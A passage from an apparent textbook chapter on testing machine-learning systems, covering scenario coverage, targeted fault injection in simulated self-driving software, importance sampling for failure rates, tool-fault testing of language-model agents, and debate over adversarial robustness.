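A scenario suite needs a list of things to cover, and somebody has to write that list. Suppose the author settles on two types of road, three kinds of weather, three kinds of road user and four manoeuvres. That makes 72 combinations, and the number of scenarios needed for full coverage depends on what the author counts:

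| Requirement | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| Every value appears at least once | 4 |
| Every pair of values appears together at least once | 12 |
| Every combination appears at least once | 72 |

Each of the three suites has 100% coverage by its own standard, but even the largest includes only one version of a pedestrian crossing a city street in the rain. Whether the car stops in time depends on the pedestrian's distance and speed, which can take any value in a range. A suite's author can divide these ranges into sections and count those too, but each divided range multiplies the number of combinations, and the dangerous distances may occupy only a small part of a section.

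Goldman and Tsotsos make a further objection about collections of test images, which also applies to suites of this kind. Collectors decide how many images they want in each category and then use whatever they can find, a method statisticians call quota sampling. It gives reliable estimates only if, among other conditions, the selection within each category is close to random. One collection of driving videos, for instance, covers a wide range of weather in four locations, but its rainy videos may differ from videos of rainy roads elsewhere in ways nobody controlled for.

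Their exception is a system that already records everything. A hospital could test a network on every X-ray it took in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, this is effectively a random sample, though only for that hospital. By the same reasoning, recordings of every trip a taxi fleet made in a city would be good evidence about that city's traffic and weaker evidence about another city's.

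### Random and targeted faults in a simulated car

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, injected faults into two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's open-source Apollo. They used six common driving scenarios, three on freeways for DriveAV and three in cities for Apollo. In 50 runs of each scenario without injected faults, neither system came dangerously close to anything, so both would have passed this scenario suite.

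The researchers then momentarily corrupted values inside the software, for example by setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting a detected obstacle. They counted a hazard if the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane.

Random single faults caused no hazards, partly because the software corrects itself. It makes new decisions many times a second, so a good value soon replaces a bad one. It combines several sensors and tracks objects over time, so it keeps tracking an obstacle that disappears from one camera image. Also, a moment of wrong acceleration on an empty road harms nobody.

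Whether a fault causes a crash therefore depends heavily on when it occurs. In one of the paper's examples, the car is travelling at about 120 km/h when another vehicle moves into its lane. The safety margin (the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the car's stopping distance) shrinks from 20 metres to 2. If the throttle command jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, the car can no longer avoid a crash, although the same fault would have been harmless a few seconds earlier.

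To find such moments, the researchers built a tool that works in four steps:

1. Run the scenario without faults and record everything.
2. For each moment and each possible fault, use a statistical model to predict the car's speed and position just after the fault.
3. Calculate the safety margin from that prediction. If it was positive without the fault and is zero or negative with it, add the fault to a list.
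4. Run the full simulation for each fault on the list.

The model is a Bayesian network, which describes how the values in the driving system influence one another. It is a rough approximation, but it takes far less time than a full simulation. These are the results:

| | Random single faults | Faults that the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Faults injected | about 5,000 | 561 |
| Hazards | 0 | 460 |
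| Time | several weeks | under 4 hours to choose, about 54 hours to simulate |

The model was right about 82% of the faults it chose. In half of those simulations, the car came within 0.32 metres of an obstacle, compared with a median of 11 metres without faults. (The paper calls every approach to within a metre a collision, so some of its 'accidents' may have been near misses.)

### How large the advantage is

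Jha and colleagues say that their method is 3,690 times faster than trying every fault. One Apollo scenario has 2,400 moments and 41 types of fault, or 98,400 possibilities, and simulating each for nine minutes would take 615 days. They divide this by the four hours that their model needed to list 561 faults. This omits the 54 hours it took to test the model's predictions by simulating those faults. It also counts the exhaustive search for only one scenario, although the listed faults came from three. With both corrections, the method is about 760 times faster.

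Even this leaves out the random-fault simulations that supplied part of the model's training data. Nobody knows how many dangerous faults the model missed, since finding out would require the exhaustive search that the method is meant to avoid.

The zero for random injection is also less conclusive than it looks, because the two methods tested different faults, partly in different systems. The three Apollo scenarios have 295,200 possible single faults, of which at least 460 are dangerous. A tester picking from these at random would hit a dangerous one about once in 640 attempts, which is about four days of simulation, and around eight times in 5,000 attempts. But 2,400 of the random experiments flipped one or two bits in the graphics processor, a much milder kind of fault, and were run in DriveAV, which the targeted search never examined.

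Random injection did find other problems. About 7% of the faults in the graphics processor made the driving software crash or freeze. Jha and colleagues expect a backup system to take over in such cases and don't count them as hazards. A fault-injection trial of the backup could test whether it would take over in time. In some experiments, faults that lasted for 10 to 100 consecutive moments also caused hazards, because the car had no chance to recover.

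The targeted search used fewer than half of the 41 types of fault. Testing all 41 equally would have spent most of the budget on types that the search never used. The targeted search is close to Hamlet and Taylor's suspicion testing, with suspicion based on a model of the car's motion.

A search can't find a hazard that the scenario makes impossible. In one of the three Apollo scenarios, all other vehicles stayed in another lane, and the tool found no dangerous faults. The car never changed lanes or had another vehicle behind it in any of the six scenarios, so the results don't cover sudden braking in front of a truck. Of the 7,200 moments in the three Apollo scenarios, 68 were dangerous, mainly when a pedestrian first appeared, when the car started to brake, and in turns. These moments would make good additions to a scenario suite.

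### A crash on the road

Jha and colleagues compare their simulated hazards with a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The car that the Tesla was following changed lanes, revealing another vehicle ahead. Autopilot accelerated towards the permitted speed and recognised the second vehicle too late.

The researchers could recreate similar situations by injecting a fault, but they attribute the real crash to the design of the object recognition system, not to a fault of that kind. A written scenario in which the car ahead moves aside and reveals a slower vehicle would test that design directly. Such a scenario is easy to write and quick to run, and the team can repeat it for every new version of the software. Search is most useful for finding situations that nobody has thought of yet.

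*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) lists several other conditions that testers can create in the same way, including a failed camera, distorted sensor data and a pattern placed on a traffic sign. It notes that testers usually inject software faults in a way that maximises coverage of code paths. For a car, the results above suggest timing the fault by the safety margin instead, since the same code runs whether or not a pedestrian is ahead.

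### Turning a search into a failure rate

A search for hazards deliberately creates dangerous situations, so the share of runs that fail is far higher than on the road. Testers can correct for this if they know how much more often each situation occurs in the tests. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the tests. The failure rate is then

$$\theta = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x),$$

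where f(x) is 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise. In other words, each failure in the tests counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the car crashes in 10% of those cases. It would take about a million simulated ordinary trips to see one crash. If half of the simulated trips include a dangerous cut-in, 1,000 trips will produce about 50 crashes. Weighting each crash by 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, corrects for the extra cut-ins. The estimated crash rate is then 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million trips, and this estimate is better than one from a million ordinary simulations.

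This calculation covers only crashes that involve a cut-in. If the tests never include a child running into the road, the estimate leaves out that danger, however many runs there are. The estimate also depends on the figure of one trip in 100,000 being right. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common, the true crash rate is ten times as high, and running more simulations won't correct the error.

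The method fits situations that occur by chance. When someone deliberately alters a traffic sign, that choice has no fixed probability to use as p(x) in the formula.

### Faults around language-model agents

A language-model agent uses tools such as a search engine, a database or a booking service, and any of them can return an error, respond late or deliver altered text. A tester can inject these faults into an existing set of tasks and compare the agent's success with and without the faults.

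Even rare faults can matter when a task has many steps. If a task takes 20 tool calls and each fails 2% of the time, an agent that never retries will complete all 20 in only 67% of attempts. Retrying each failed call once raises this to over 99% if the failures are independent. If a service stays down for the whole task, retrying doesn't help, and the agent has to find another way or tell the user that it can't finish. If only the reply was lost, a retry may book the same flight twice, like the double charge in the online shop. A test that injects only brief errors before each call would miss both problems.

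Small trials can also mislead, because an agent may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks when there are no faults and 72 of another 100 when there are. The margin of error for the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the drop of 8 could be chance. Repeating each task several times under both conditions helps, since some tasks are harder than others. Testers also need a way to check the outcome, such as counting the flights actually booked. A second language model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the agent.

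### Whether adversarial failures matter in use

Many practitioners doubt that adversarial inputs deserve much attention. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about them but found that the subject "looks futuristic". *Ares* attributes this partly to researchers' usual assumptions about attackers, which give practitioners little reason to worry. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that finding the smallest harmful change requires full knowledge of the network, which an attacker may not have. A company that sorts its own product photographs has little reason to give up six points of accuracy on ordinary inputs for protection against an attack it is unlikely to face.

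*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defends adversarial testing even where nobody expects an attack. On some tasks, networks are more accurate than people, but tiny changes to the input can reduce them to guessing, far below the accuracy of any human. The paper infers that networks and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and treats adversarial robustness as a separate measure of progress. It also notes that people seem vulnerable to some adversarial images when they have little time to look. This is a good reason for researchers to study adversarial inputs, but a weaker reason for a company to expect failures in ordinary use, because a network can depend on strange features that happen to work on nearly every photograph its customers take.

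The case for adversarial search is stronger when someone stands to gain from a failure, as with a spam filter or a system that checks identity documents, and when the system runs very often. A failure that occurs on one trip in a million will happen about once a day in a fleet that makes a million trips a day.

The value of adversarial search for driving depends largely on whether it stays within what can happen on a road. A simulated crash that occurs only when a pedestrian runs at 60 km/h can safely be ignored, but one that follows a brief throttle fault is worth preventing if the hardware can produce such a fault. The repair may also help with other problems. DriveAV, for example, has a separate network that detects free road rather than obstacles. When Jha and colleagues deleted obstacles from DriveAV's list, this network usually kept the car safe, and it would do the same if the obstacle-detection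 network failed to recognise a pedestrian.
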